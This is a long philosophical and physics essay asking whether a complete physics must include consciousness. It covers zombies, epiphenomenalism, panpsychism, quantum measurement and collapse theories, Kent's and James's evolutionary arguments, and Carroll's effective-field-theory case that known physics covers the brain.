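# Must fundamental physics explain consciousness? The argument and the quantum theories

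## What would it mean for physics to explain consciousness?

Quantum theories of consciousness tie subjective experience to the behaviour of matter at the scale of atoms and below. Physicists proposed most of them, and a few philosophers and medical researchers proposed the rest. The oldest date from the 1930s. These theories are part of a wider dispute over whether a complete theory of physics would have to mention experience. Some physicists and philosophers think it would, because a full account of nature has to include which physical systems are conscious and what difference that makes. Others think the known laws already cover everything a brain does, so laws about consciousness would have nothing left to explain.

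### Pain and the hard problem

A woman puts her hand on a hot stove. Receptors in her skin fire, a signal runs to the spinal cord and back, and muscles in her arm contract and pull the hand away. A moment later she says "ouch", and the next week she is more careful. A physiologist can hope to trace all of this, step by step, as matter in motion. But the burn also hurts, and in this debate "consciousness" means felt experience like this pain. Nagel (1974) gave the usual definition in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, that a creature is conscious when there is "something it is like" to be it, for the creature itself. The word can also mean being awake or being able to report one's thoughts, and people who switch between these meanings often talk past each other.

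Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, separated two sorts of question about such a case. The easy problems, which Chalmers guessed would take a century or two, include how the nervous system tells hot from warm, turns attention to the hand, and produces the words "it hurts". In each, the thing to explain is a function, and a mechanism that performs the function explains it. The hard problem is why the performance of all those functions comes with experience. Chalmers contrasted this with the gene. Being a gene just means storing hereditary information and passing it on, so once a biologist has shown how DNA does this, nobody can sensibly ask why DNA is also a gene. But someone who knew every nerve impulse in the woman's body could still sensibly ask why it hurt.

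Physicalists think that this question has an answer within physics, or that it will stop looking like a question. They hold that everything, including experience, is physical or fixed by the physical facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) illustrates this with the philosopher David Lewis's example of pictures printed in dots. Two such pictures can't differ in symmetry or clutter unless their dots differ somewhere. In the same way, if physicalism is true, any world with exactly the same particles and laws as ours is the same in every other respect, including the pain of touching a hot stove. Most philosophers regard this as a minimum requirement for physicalism. A view that is hardly physicalist could still meet it, by holding that pain is distinct from any brain event but must accompany certain brain events in every possible world.

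A philosophical zombie would be a counterexample. It is an atom-for-atom duplicate of the woman that snatches its hand from the stove, says "ouch" and complains for the rest of the day, but feels nothing. The argument against physicalism requires only that zombies are possible, and hardly anyone believes they exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* gives the argument two premises: zombies are conceivable, meaning that we cannot rule them out by reasoning alone, and whatever is conceivable is possible. Saul Kripke raised the same issue by asking whether God, after making every particle and putting it in place, had anything left to do before stoves could hurt people.

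Physicalists have attacked both premises. Daniel Dennett thought that people who claim to imagine a zombie have not imagined it thoroughly. He held that consciousness is a large complex of informational capacities, so a duplicate with all those capacities would be conscious. Many others grant that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. They hold that pain is identical with some brain process, and that people can learn this only by empirical investigation, just as they learned that water is H₂O. Daniel Stoljar's objection bears more directly on quantum theories. He argues that nobody can yet conceive of a complete physical duplicate, because nobody knows all the relevant physical facts, and the missing facts might be the ones that explain experience.

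The main argument for physicalism starts from causal closure, the claim that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical one. The woman's arm moved because muscles contracted, the muscles contracted because of nerve impulses, and so on back to the stove, with no gap in the chain. Closure still allows physical events to have non-physical effects. Montero's example in *Varieties of Causal Closure* is a punch in the gut, which could put a non-physical soul into a state of pain without violating closure. The argument's other premises are that pain makes people cry out and that an event does not normally have two separate sufficient causes. (A death by firing squad is an exception, but it is hard to believe that every cry of pain has two sufficient causes in this way.) Together with closure, these premises imply that the pain is nothing over and above physical events.

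Epiphenomenalists avoid the conclusion by holding that physical events cause experience but experience has no physical effects. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism*, the same neural process causes both a person's pain and their wince, so the two occur together as a falling barometer and a storm do. The stove example gives this view some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) points out that people who touch a hot stove pull their hand away before they feel anything, so pain is at least not necessary for the withdrawal.

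The usual objection is that if the pain does not cause the words "it hurts", the woman would apparently say them whether or not it hurt, so her words would be no evidence of pain, even to herself. Epiphenomenalists answer that the brain event behind the words does not occur without the pain, so the words are as reliable a sign of pain as the barometer is of the weather. Michael Pauen replied that they could never find out that the two occur together, because a memory of past pain would be the same if there had been none. William James objected separately on evolutionary grounds.

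Panpsychists hold that the basic constituents of matter have some very simple form of experience. They are trying to avoid having to explain how experience comes from matter that has none. The stove itself need not feel anything. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism* describes, electrons may have extremely basic experience while a rock has none of its own. The woman's pain either consists of the tiny experiences of particles in her brain or arises from them as something new. The main difficulty for the view is the combination problem, which is to explain how the tiny experiences of many particles could add up to one pain.

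One can also deny closure itself, for instance by appealing to quantum theory. In a deterministic physics, the state of a nervous system and its surroundings at one moment fixes what happens next, so a non-physical pain that affected either would break the laws. Quantum theory gives only probabilities for individual events. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Approaches to Consciousness* (2004), the original motive for connecting the theory with the mind was the hope that this randomness would leave room for free will. It leaves little room, because the laws still fix the statistics over many events, and a mind that regularly biased the outcomes would disturb those statistics. Mere chance is also of little use to somebody who wants to act for a reason.

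### A particle, an instrument and a reader

An electron has a property called spin, which comes out either up or down when someone measures it along a vertical line. Quantum theory assigns the electron a quantum state, the mathematical object from which physicists calculate the probabilities of outcomes. Suppose the state is

0.6 |up⟩ + 0.8 |down⟩

This is a superposition, a quantum state that combines two or more alternatives. The numbers are the amplitudes of the alternatives. The Born rule sets an outcome's probability equal to the squared size of its amplitude, so the chance is 0.36 for up and 0.64 for down. The rule also holds for more than two alternatives. Gassab, Pusuluk and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective*, apply it to a packet of energy spread evenly over N sites in a microtubule, a hollow protein tube inside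 cells. Each site has amplitude 1/√N, so a measurement finds the energy at any given site with probability 1/N.

A second kind of measurement shows that the probabilities do not merely express ignorance of whether the electron is up or down. If the instrument is turned on its side, the possible outcomes are left and right. The state "right" is an equal combination of up and down, with amplitude 1/√2 for each, so the amplitude for finding the electron in it is (0.6 + 0.8)/√2, or about 0.99, and the probability is 0.98. In a batch of electrons of which 36 per cent are up and 64 per cent are down, each electron comes out right half the time, so the probability is 0.50. The superposition and the mixed batch therefore give the same results in a vertical measurement but clearly different results in a sideways one. Physicists call this effect interference, and it comes from adding the amplitudes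 before squaring.

Now let an instrument measure the electron vertically. Its pointer starts at "ready" and moves to U if the electron is up and to D if it is down. The Schrödinger equation, the standard law for how quantum states change, is linear: it treats each part of a superposition as if the other part were absent. Electron and instrument therefore end up in the joint state

0.6 |up⟩|U⟩ + 0.8 |down⟩|D⟩

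The two are now entangled, which means that they have a joint state that nobody can write as separate states of each. (Multiply a|up⟩ + b|down⟩ by c|U⟩ + d|D⟩. To match the joint state, ac must be 0.6 and bd must be 0.8, while ad and bc must both be 0. But then the product abcd is 0.48 and also 0.)

A person comes in and reads the pointer. Her brain consists of atoms too, and if the same equation holds for it the result is

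0.6 |up⟩|U⟩|she sees U⟩ + 0.8 |down⟩|D⟩|she sees D⟩

The equation never reduces the superposition to one alternative. Yet she reports a single reading, and over many runs it is D about 64 times in 100. Textbooks account for this by adding collapse, in which measurement changes the superposition into one of its alternatives, with the probabilities given by the Born rule. John von Neumann, the mathematician who put the theory into its standard form, kept both the equation's smooth, reversible change and the abrupt, random change of collapse. He also found that the line between observed and observer can be drawn at the instrument or at the person's brain without affecting the results on the electron. Physicists who think that consciousness causes collapse have relied on this freedom.

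Decoherence removes part of the puzzle. It is the loss of observable interference between alternatives as a system becomes entangled with its surroundings. Go back to the lone electron, and let some stray particles pass it before the sideways measurement. They end up in one state if the electron is up and in another if it is down. Write s for the overlap of those two states, from 1 if they are identical to 0 if they are perfectly distinguishable. In the simplest case the chance of right becomes

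0.5 + 0.48 s

With s = 1 this equals 0.98, as for the superposition, and with s = 0 it equals 0.50, as for the mixed batch. Air and light strike a laboratory pointer so often that s falls to nearly zero at once, which is why nobody sees interference between pointer positions. How fast s falls for molecules in a warm brain is disputed. Gassab and colleagues warn that a packet of energy that may turn up at either of two sites in a microtubule need not be in a superposition of both, because an ordinary mixture can give the same probabilities.

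Decoherence does not choose an outcome, though. Both alternatives remain in the joint state with the same amplitudes as before, but we can no longer show that they belong to one superposition. This leaves the measurement problem, the question of whether, when and why collapse happens. It arises because three plausible statements conflict: the quantum state completely describes the electron, instrument and reader; it always changes by the Schrödinger equation; and the reader gets one result.

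- On the many-worlds interpretation both results occur, each seen by a different successor of the reader, and nothing ever collapses.
- In pilot-wave theory particles have definite positions at all times and the wave guides them, so the quantum state is only part of the description.
- In an objective collapse theory collapse is a physical process with its own law, and it happens whether or not anyone is looking.
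- On agent-centred views such as QBism the quantum state expresses a person's own expectations about what she will find, and collapse is the revision she makes when she reads the pointer.

Physicists have not settled on one interpretation of quantum mechanics. The choice matters for theories that tie conscious experience to collapse, because they need collapses to be real, and in many-worlds and pilot-wave theory there are none.

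### Three claims under one name

People use "quantum consciousness" for at least three claims. One is that consciousness acts on quantum states. In the example, the electron and pointer would stay in superposition until the reader became aware of the pointer. Such a theory gives consciousness a causal role but, as Chalmers observed, it uses consciousness to explain a quantum process and leaves open how consciousness arises.

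Another claim is that quantum processes produce consciousness. The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff hold that gravity-related collapses occur in microtubules and that each such collapse is an elementary conscious event. The woman's pain at the stove would be made of these events. The hard problem remains, since one can ask why a collapse should hurt, just as one can ask why a nerve impulse should.

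The least ambitious claim is that quantum effects only help the brain to process information. The physicist Matthew Fisher has proposed that entangled nuclear spins in clusters of calcium phosphate could make separate neurons release their signalling chemicals in a coordinated way. If Fisher is right, signals about the burn may travel partly by quantum means, but this would not explain why it hurts. The claim still goes beyond the accepted view that quantum events occur in the brain, as they do in all matter, and that chemistry would not work without them. It is controversial whether superposition or entanglement affects the brain activity that goes with thinking and feeling.

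A theory can combine these claims, so it takes care to see which of them an experiment would support. Friedrich Beck and John Eccles proposed in 1992 that a quantum tunnelling process triggers the release of transmitter at a synapse, the junction between two neurons. This is a claim about information processing. They added, without further justification, that a mental intention can briefly raise the probability of release, which would mean that consciousness acts on quantum events. An experiment could confirm the tunnelling without testing whether intentions have this effect.

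Quantum cognition is a separate subject, despite its name. Its researchers use the mathematics of quantum theory to model judgements and decisions, without claiming that there is any special quantum physics in the brain. Their standard case is the order effect in surveys, where the answers to a question depend on which question came before it. Quantum measurements behave in a similar way. The electron of the example comes out up 36 per cent of the time when it is measured vertically, but 50 per cent of the time if it is measured sideways first. In 2014 Wang and colleagues found a regularity, called the QQ equation, that the quantum models predict for many pairs of yes-or-no questions. The share of people who answer yes to one question and no to the other is the same in both orders, even though the answers to each question shift. The quantum models also tend to need fewer adjustable quantities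 than competing classical models.

That is decent evidence for the mathematics but not for quantum states in neurons, because order matters in many everyday processes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on quantum approaches also describes how a wholly classical brain could show the same pattern. Each mental state corresponds to many neural states. If these are grouped in a way that fits the network's dynamics badly, two mental descriptions can be formally incompatible, as vertical and sideways spin are.

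Quantum healing, the alternative-medicine belief that the mind can cure illness through quantum effects, lacks even the mathematics. Its promoters use words such as "entanglement" without specifying a system, a state or an amplitude, so no one can calculate a probability and compare it with what happens to patients.

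## Why think a complete physics must include consciousness?

Adrian Kent, a quantum physicist at Cambridge, made a case for putting experience into physics in *Night Thoughts of a Quantum Physicist* (2000) and has restated it several times since. Kent drew on Chalmers and on an essay that William James published in 1879. The argument has four steps:

1. Experience is a natural phenomenon, and nobody can derive from the known laws of physics which systems have it.
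2. A complete physics therefore needs a further law that assigns experiences to physical states.
3. If experience had no effect on matter, it would be an incredible coincidence that pleasure mostly goes with what helps us survive and pain with what harms us.
4. So experience does affect matter, and the known laws do not describe the behaviour of conscious beings exactly.

Physicalists reject the argument at the start. Others accept the further law but leave the behaviour of matter alone, as Chalmers did in 1995.

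### Digestion and the red giraffe

Nobody considers physics incomplete because it lacks a mathematical theory of digestion. As Kent explains, any statement about digestion amounts to a statement about the densities of various chemicals in the gut, which physicists know in principle how to derive from existing laws. No one knows how to do the same with the statement "I see a red giraffe". A physicist could follow the light from the giraffe to the eye, and the nerve impulses from the eye to the speaker's mouth. But to conclude that the speaker sees red, she would need a rule connecting patterns of impulses with experiences, and the known laws contain no such rule. Chalmers used the idea of zombies to argue that everything in physical theory is compatible with the absence of consciousness. He later told a physics conference, according to Nautilus' *Neuroscience Weighs in on Physics’ Biggest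 Questions* (2021), "We won't have a theory of everything without a theory of consciousness."

Kent's second reason is that all the evidence for physics reaches physicists as conscious impressions or memories of them. They deal with this by assuming what Kent calls psycho-physical parallelism, the idea that whatever a person perceives corresponds to something happening in her brain. A good theory must then explain how a pointer's position becomes correlated with an event in the brain of the person reading it. It must also allow enough to happen in her brain to represent everything she experiences. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), Kent still holds that nobody can claim a complete account of physics that leaves out consciousness, because consciousness supplies all the evidence.

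The point about evidence does not by itself show that physics must include consciousness. Astronomers learn about distant galaxies through telescopes and need to know how telescopes work, but ordinary optics explains that, and nobody lists telescopes among the basic constituents of nature. Likewise, experience needs its own place in physics only if ordinary physics can't account for it, so the argument depends on the giraffe example.

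Physicalists respond to the giraffe example in two ways. Chalmers called these type-A and type-B materialism in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, a reply to critics. Type-A materialists think that explaining how the speaker tells red from other colours, remembers the animal and talks about it leaves nothing more to explain. They think seeing is a process like digestion, though more complicated. Type-B materialists agree that there is a distinct problem but think physicalism can accommodate it, often by identifying seeing red with a brain process.

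Kent replies that it is an objective fact that people have experiences, and that this fact does not follow from quantum theory or general relativity. He also concedes that argument rarely changes anyone's mind on this question. People tend to take a side early in life, and the other side's view then seems to them like an elementary mistake.

Jenann Ismael, a philosopher of physics, thinks physicists can stay out of this dispute. In *Why physics should care about the mind*, Ismael (2022) points out that the arguments that experience is not physical rely on the possibility of zombies, which behave exactly as we do but have no experience. If experience can be absent without changing how we behave, it makes no difference to how anything moves, and a physicist who ignores it will never make a wrong prediction as a result. If experience does move matter, physicists could detect it by its effects,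 define it by its causal role and treat it as one more physical quantity. They do need an account of observation, but it only has to explain how information about an instrument's pointer gets into a brain and guides what the person does next.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that the hard problem alone shows a fault in present physics, but it does not answer the claim that a list of everything in nature would have to include pain. So far, whether physics is incomplete without experience depends on whether "physics" means the science of how matter moves or the theory of everything there is.

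### A law for assigning experiences

In *Quanta and Qualia*, Kent (2016) wrote that the missing law would have to be a set of rules for working out the state of a system's consciousness, C(S), from its physical state, S. C(S) might be empty for a stone, and it should be a list for a family, which contains several separate consciousnesses.

The rules would also have to be short. A dictionary that listed every brain state beside its experience would not count as a law. Neuroscientists can already report that waking brains are generally conscious and that certain regions are active when people see or smell something. Kent compares these findings to knowing that stones fall, birds go up when they flap hard and clouds float. Such statements are true, but each describes only one kind of complicated object, and physicists later replaced them with a few equations about simpler things.

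C(S) would have to leave out most of the information in S. Kent's figures for the brain are roughly 10¹¹ neurons, each firing about 100 times a second, or 10¹³ signals a second. Conscious thought involves far less information. People deciding whether a string of letters is a word process about 100 bits a second, not all of them consciously. They recognise an object from among 100,000 kinds in about a tenth of a second, which is 17 bits, or 170 bits a second. If each neural signal counts as one bit, the brain handles about a hundred billion bits for every bit that could be conscious. (An average of 100 firings a second is high, but even at one a second the ratio would be a billion to one.) The gap is wider still at the level of atoms, since the brain has about 10²⁶ of them and each needs three coordinates.

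These figures measure how fast people can use information, which may differ from how much they experience. Kent admits that introspection is hard to calibrate and that nobody can rule out that every neuron firing slightly alters what a person feels, though this seems unlikely. Nautilus describes a 24-year-old woman who went to a Chinese hospital with dizziness and nausea, where a scan showed that she had no cerebellum. She lacked about three-quarters of the usual number of neurons but seemed as conscious as anyone else.

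Kent calls a rule that picks out the experienced part of the brain's information a data selection principle. He has no serious candidate, but he illustrates the idea with what he calls a cartoon. He divides space into cubes with sides of length L, larger than a small molecule and perhaps not much larger than a neuron. He then uses quantum theory to calculate the average density of matter in each cube every L/c seconds, where c is the speed of light. He also supposes a fixed list of elementary experiences, such as a spot of red, each with a mathematical condition on the densities in nearby cubes over the recent past. If a condition covers N cubes in every direction and N steps back in time, it involves about 8N⁴ densities, or 80,000 if N is 10. Wherever a condition holds, the corresponding experience occurs. A last rule joins experiences into one mind if a chain of others links them with no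 gap longer than K cubes.

The cartoon shows how demanding the task is. The conditions would have to hold in brains but mostly fail in the skull and the air around it, because otherwise brains would not have separate minds. They would also have to produce the right experiences for every brain state that anyone has reported on, while being much simpler than the list of those reports. Anyone who found such conditions could predict what a person in a given brain state was experiencing and compare the prediction with what she said.

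A functionalist, who thinks that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, would look for the selection principle in ordinary neuroscience. Some information in the brain reaches memory, speech and deliberate action, but most does not. If being experienced just means being available in this way, then the brain's wiring determines what is experienced and no fundamental law is needed. Kent's opponents already have a research programme for finding the principle, while Kent has only the cartoon. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory lies between the two. Tononi applies one mathematical rule to any network, of neurons or other parts, and places consciousness at the scale where the network's collective information is greatest. Sceptics doubt that any such quantity measures experience.

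### Chalmers's extra laws

In 1995 Chalmers proposed accepting experience as a basic feature of the world, alongside mass and charge. New psychophysical laws would describe how experience depends on physical processes. Physicists had made a similar move in the nineteenth century, when they found that they could not explain electromagnetism in mechanical terms and added charge and electromagnetic forces to their list of fundamental things.

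Chalmers suggested two constraints on the laws linking physical processes to experience. First, the structure of experience should match the structure of the information that the brain uses to control behaviour. For example, the colours we see vary in three ways, so visual processing should have a corresponding three-way structure. Second, any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation should have the same experiences, whether they are made of neurons or silicon chips. His more speculative guess at the basic law was that information has both a physical side and an experienced one.

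The new laws would leave the equations for matter unchanged. Chalmers thought that the physical laws already form a closed system, which the new ones would only supplement. This makes the proposal easy to reconcile with everything physicists have measured, but Kent points out a drawback. Given T, the finished theory of matter, fields and spacetime, and the state of someone's brain and surroundings, a physicist could predict everything that the person would do and say, or at least the probabilities, without knowing anything about consciousness. C(S) would be what Kent calls "an extra interesting detail", so the proposal amounts to epiphenomenalism or something very close to it.

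### James on pleasure and pain

Epiphenomenalism, then called the automaton theory, was fashionable among physiologists in the 1870s. T. H. Huxley compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which does nothing to turn the wheels. James answered in *Are We Automata?* that consciousness has developed gradually in the animal series, as useful organs do, and that something without effects can't be useful.

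James first looked for a use for consciousness in the unreliability of large brains. A frog without its cerebral hemispheres is as regular as a machine. It croaks once for each pinch and swims until a stick touches its hands. A human brain responds to countless slight cues, and James thought it would act at random unless consciousness favoured some impulses over others. He conceded at the end that such a brain might act sensibly on average without this help. Most biologists would now say that it does, because natural selection and learning bias it towards sensible behaviour.

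James's argument from pleasure and pain has lasted better. Burns, hunger, suffocation and exhaustion are unpleasant, while eating when hungry and resting when tired are pleasant. The philosopher Herbert Spencer had explained this by natural selection. James estimated that an animal that enjoyed suffocating and put its head under water would survive for four or five minutes. But the explanation works only if feelings affect behaviour. If they don't, selection acts on behaviour alone, and burning might as well give "a thrill of delight" and breathing cause agony. James knew of exceptions, such as the pleasure of getting drunk, but thought they concerned things that are not vital or not universal. Borrowing a physiologist's remark, he added that if all rivers ran with alcohol, either everyone would hate it or our nerves would tolerate it.

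Kent extended the point from pleasure and pain to everything we are conscious of. Someone running from a tiger is conscious of the tiger. If her consciousness has no effect on her running, she might equally be conscious of nothing, or of the number of neutrons in her kneecaps. People are actually conscious of something more like an "executive summary" of facts that bear on their survival. Kent thinks almost any simple law for C(S) would make people conscious of something useless, so anyone who believes in such a law and also believes that experience has no effects has to believe that the law gives useful experience by great luck.

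The standard reply is that natural selection also produces by-products. Frank Jackson's 1982 example is the polar bear's heavy coat. The coat evolved because it is warm, and it is heavy only because warm coats are heavy. Pain could likewise be an unselected by-product of useful brain states. Klein (2019), in *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism*, points out that James knew about by-products and had sensible tests for them. James classed the fear of heights as one because it varies enormously between people and does a climber more harm than good. By contrast, practically everyone finds passing a gallstone worse than having chapped lips, and greater damage usually hurts more. Thirst and a sprained ankle also feel different from each other, each in a way that suits its remedy. Biologists normally take such complexity and precision as signs that selection has shaped a trait directly.

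An epiphenomenalist can reply that the shadow of a bird's wing is also complex and precise, although its shape does nothing for the bird. Selection shaped the wing, and the laws of light determine the shape of its shadow. Similarly, selection could have given the brain finely graded signals of damage, and a simple psychophysical law could produce experiences graded in the same way. This would explain why gallstones feel more intense than chapped lips, but not why the feelings range from discomfort to agony rather than from mild pleasure to ecstasy.

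The epiphenomenalist can add that the law itself makes states that drive an animal away from something feel bad. That replaces thousands of coincidences with one. But avoidance is not a notion in fundamental physics, and of all the possible laws, this is the one that would make inert feelings seem to guide us. William Robinson, who defends epiphenomenalism, does not rest his defence on removing this difficulty. In *James's Evolutionary Argument*, he notes that physicalism and the view that a non-physical mind acts on the brain have problems too, so epiphenomenalism might be no worse overall. That is a fair point about how to choose between theories, but the match between feeling and benefit still counts against his.

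Functionalists don't face this problem. For them pain just is the state that injury causes and that makes a creature pull away, protect the wound and be more careful next time. A state that made people press their hands onto stoves would not be pain, so there is no match to explain. Those who identify pain with a brain process also have a fairly good answer. The brain process has effects, so pain does too, and selection can favour it. If asked why this process feels bad, they reply that an identity needs no further explanation. James's argument therefore gives a physicalist no reason to expect new laws. It matters only to those who already believe that experience is something more than brain activity, and it gives them a reason to think that this something should have effects.

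### Would giving experience effects explain the match?

Letting experience act on the brain removes some of the puzzle. Being conscious of a thing might speed up the brain's analysis of it or help fix it in memory. Creatures conscious of tigers would then leave more descendants than creatures conscious of their kneecaps. Kent adds that even a slight effect might be enough, since small advantages can accumulate over the history of life.

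Pleasure and pain remain as puzzling as before. In a world where pain drew animals towards its cause and pleasure drove them away, selection would favour animals that found eating agonising and being burned delightful, and they would behave just like real animals. Given that pain causes avoidance, selection explains why burns hurt, but not why pain causes avoidance. Joseph Corabi, who had defended James in 2008, raised this difficulty when he turned against the argument in *The Misuse and Failure of the Evolutionary Argument* (2014).

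Kent has sketched a way for experience to alter the probabilities of quantum events, but he too admits that evolution would work equally well in this sketch if pleasure and pain were reversed. He hopes the problem might look different to someone who knew the real laws linking matter and experience, but he does not see how, and he allows that it may be insoluble on this or any other approach. In 2026 he was "still struggling" to outline a model in which experience has effects and the way it fits with survival makes sense.

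This considerably weakens the third step. The match of pleasure with benefit and pain with harm is the most striking evidence against the view that experience has no effects, but the view that it does have effects doesn't explain the match either. Only the weaker point remains, that the contents of consciousness are useful.

### Talking zombies

The match between what people experience and what they say about it also needs explaining. Epiphenomenalists say that a brain event causes both the experience and the words. Adam Brownstein thinks this only hides the coincidence, and in *On the Causal Efficacy of Qualia* (2025) imagines an island whose people have all been zombies from birth and have never met anyone conscious. If experience makes no difference to behaviour, the islanders should develop a language and philosophy like ours, including descriptions of how colours look and of the unity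 of the self. Brownstein finds this extremely unlikely.

Brownstein uses pilot-wave theory to explain the usual zombie story. In this theory, the particles' starting positions determine which of the possible histories in the wave becomes real. He supposes that experience has been steering the particles from one history towards another. A world with the same physical history as ours but no experience is then a possible zombie world. But because nothing steers the particles in that world, they must have started in exactly the positions that would one day lead people to write about the blueness of the sea. Brownstein concludes that zombies are possible but fine-tuned, and that the Born rule can't be strictly correct.

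Brownstein gives no calculation for the claim that the islanders would be unlikely to talk about experience, and this is the argument's weak point. Illusionists, who hold that consciousness as Chalmers describes it is an illusion produced by the brain, expect the opposite. An animal that keeps track of its own perceptions, but not of the neurons behind them, could well come to describe those perceptions as simple, private and hard to explain. If so, zombies would talk about experience from almost any starting positions, and no fine-tuning would be needed. Illusionists add that our own situation is no different from the islanders'. Most people find this impossible to believe about themselves, which is a serious objection to illusionism but does not make the island any less probable.

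Brownstein also argues, mistakenly, that a person could not recognise herself in a mirror and act on it if the quantum state changed only according to a linear equation. Linearity only keeps the parts of a superposition from affecting each other, and feedback can still work within each part, as it does in a thermostat.

Brownstein relies on quantum theory to fit experience into physics, but Kent's argument does not depend on it. Kent noted in 2000 that the same reasoning would work in Newton's physics, and he sees no compelling reason to think that the problem of consciousness is linked to the problems of quantum theory. He also acknowledges that the known laws describe living creatures very well and that nobody has seen a dramatic anomaly, so any effect of experience on matter would have to be very subtle.

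## Does known physics leave room for consciousness in matter?

Panpsychists can say that experience has physical effects without having to change any law of physics. On one version of their view, an electron's mass and charge are very simple forms of experience, so experience is what makes one electron repel another. The physicist Sean Carroll argued in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics* (2021) that this would explain nothing about what people do or say. He thinks a theory in which consciousness did affect behavior would have to change laws that physicists have tested extremely well.

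### What matter does and what it is

In *The analysis of matter*, Russell (1927) observed that a blind man can know the whole of physics. He could work out what light does to a sighted person's eye and brain, but he could not learn from physics that one of these effects in the brain is an experience of seeing. Russell concluded that physicists discover only the "causal skeleton" of the world. They learn the structure of events and which events lead to which, but nothing about what the events are like in themselves.

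The astronomer Arthur Eddington made a similar point in *The nature of the physical world* (1928), using an exam question about an elephant that slides down a grassy hill. The elephant enters the calculation as two tons, a reading on a weighing machine, and the slope as 60 degrees, a reading on a protractor. The answer is a reading on a watch. The definitions of physics are also circular, since electric force is what moves a charge, and a charge is what exerts electric force. Eddington thought that each of us knows what lies behind the readings only in the case of our own brain, where we find consciousness. He thought it "rather silly" to assume that matter has a nature inconsistent with thought and then to wonder where thought comes from.

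The philosopher Philip Goff has built an argument for panpsychism on these ideas. In the version he published in 2017, in Oxford University Press' *Are electrons conscious?*, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The physical sciences describe only what matter does.
2. Matter must also have an intrinsic nature, which is what it is apart from what it does.
3. The only intrinsic nature we know is that of our own brains, and it involves experience.
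4. The simplest hypothesis is that the rest of matter has the same kind of nature.
5. So all matter probably involves experience.

Russell did not go this far. He held that we know much about the structure of events that nobody perceives and nothing about their quality. Eddington expected the rest of nature to be continuous with what he found in his own mind, but doubted that all of it was conscious in the full sense.

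The second premise is hard to test. Goff argues that without intrinsic natures the definitions of physics would be circular, as with force and charge. Many physicists can accept this circularity because the definitions also connect with instruments, which is enough for making predictions. In defence of the fourth premise, Goff notes that physicists prefer Einstein's special relativity to an older theory by Lorentz that makes the same predictions, because Einstein's is simpler. But the sample behind Goff's hypothesis is badly biased. The only matter we can know from the inside is the matter that does the knowing, so we could never have come across matter without experience, however common it may be.

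Galen Strawson, also a philosopher, started from physicalism itself. In 2006 Strawson, in *Realistic Monism*, argued:

1. Everything concrete is physical.
2. Experience is real and concrete, so it is physical too.
3. All physical things consist entirely of the same basic constituents.
4. Experience cannot come from constituents that are wholly without it.
5. So at least some of the basic constituents involve experience.

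Strawson thought it a short step from "some" to "all". Most physicalists reject the fourth premise. Strawson accepts that molecules that are not liquid can form a liquid, and the way they slide past one another fully explains how. Nobody has a similar explanation for experience. As Goff summarises the argument in *Experiences Don't Sum*, if experience could arise in a way that even God could not understand, we would have to allow that anything might arise from anything, even something from nothing.

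Goff nevertheless rejects Strawson's argument. Even if every electron in a brain had a little experience, panpsychists would still face the combination problem, so they have no intelligible account of human experience either. Carroll rejects the fourth premise. He thinks consciousness is weakly emergent, meaning it is a large-scale pattern in the behaviour of small parts that are not conscious. In a blog post, *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)*, he compares being conscious to being alive or being a table. He admits he has no good ideas about how consciousness works, so the comparison expresses what he expects neuroscientists to find.

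### A theory with its limits built in

Carroll's confidence comes from the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity. It describes a set of fields, each with a value at every point in space. Particles are ripples in these fields, and the ripples come in whole numbers. The theory does not cover dark matter, black holes or the Big Bang. But Carroll argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021) that it describes all the particles and forces that matter in everyday life, including those in a brain.

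Usually only experiment can show where a theory stops working. Newton's law of gravity fails when gravity is strong, as astronomers found from Mercury's orbit, but one could not have guessed this from the law. It might have failed for very weak gravity instead, or for antimatter. The Core Theory is different because it is an effective field theory, one that physicists expect to hold only when particles exchange less than a certain amount of energy. This limit is the cutoff, written Λ. To construct such a theory, physicists average over everything that happens above the cutoff, where there may be unknown particles or where space itself may break down into something else. All those unknown processes then affect events below the cutoff only through a few measurable numbers, such as masses and charges, and through a series of small corrections. For the simplest kind of field, φ, the potential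 energy has the form

V(φ) = ½m²φ² + c₃Λφ³ + c₄φ⁴ + (c₅/Λ)φ⁵ + (c₆/Λ²)φ⁶ + …

Here m is the mass of the field's particles, and c₃, c₄ and so on are plain numbers that physicists expect to be around 1. Because φ has units of energy, each power of φ beyond the fourth makes a term smaller by a factor of roughly E/Λ in a process with energy E. At energies far below the cutoff, those terms are too small to matter.

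Experimenters have tested the Core Theory in collisions where individual particles exchange up to about 10¹¹ electron volts (eV). The chemical and electrical processes in living tissue involve less than 10² eV. For example, removing the electron from a hydrogen atom takes 13.6 eV, and breaking a bond between two carbon atoms takes 3.6 eV. With E at 10² eV and Λ at 10¹¹ eV, the φ⁵ term is about a billion times smaller than the φ⁴ term, and the φ⁶ term is a billion times smaller again. Although a brain has about 10²⁷ particles, the theory's limit applies to the energy of each encounter between particles, not to the number of encounters. The theory also requires gravity to be weak, as it is everywhere except close to a black hole.

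Any undiscovered particle or force that affects electrons in the brain should also show up when electrons collide with their antiparticles, because quantum field theory ties the rates of the two processes together. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, checked for such particles by measuring how quickly the Z boson, a heavy particle, decays. The more kinds of light particle it can decay into, the faster it decays. The result corresponded to 2.984 kinds of neutrino, with an uncertainty of 0.008, and three kinds were already known. This rules out any further particle with less than half the Z boson's mass that interacts with ordinary matter at least as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos interact so weakly that only about one of those that pass through a person in a lifetime hits an atom in her body.

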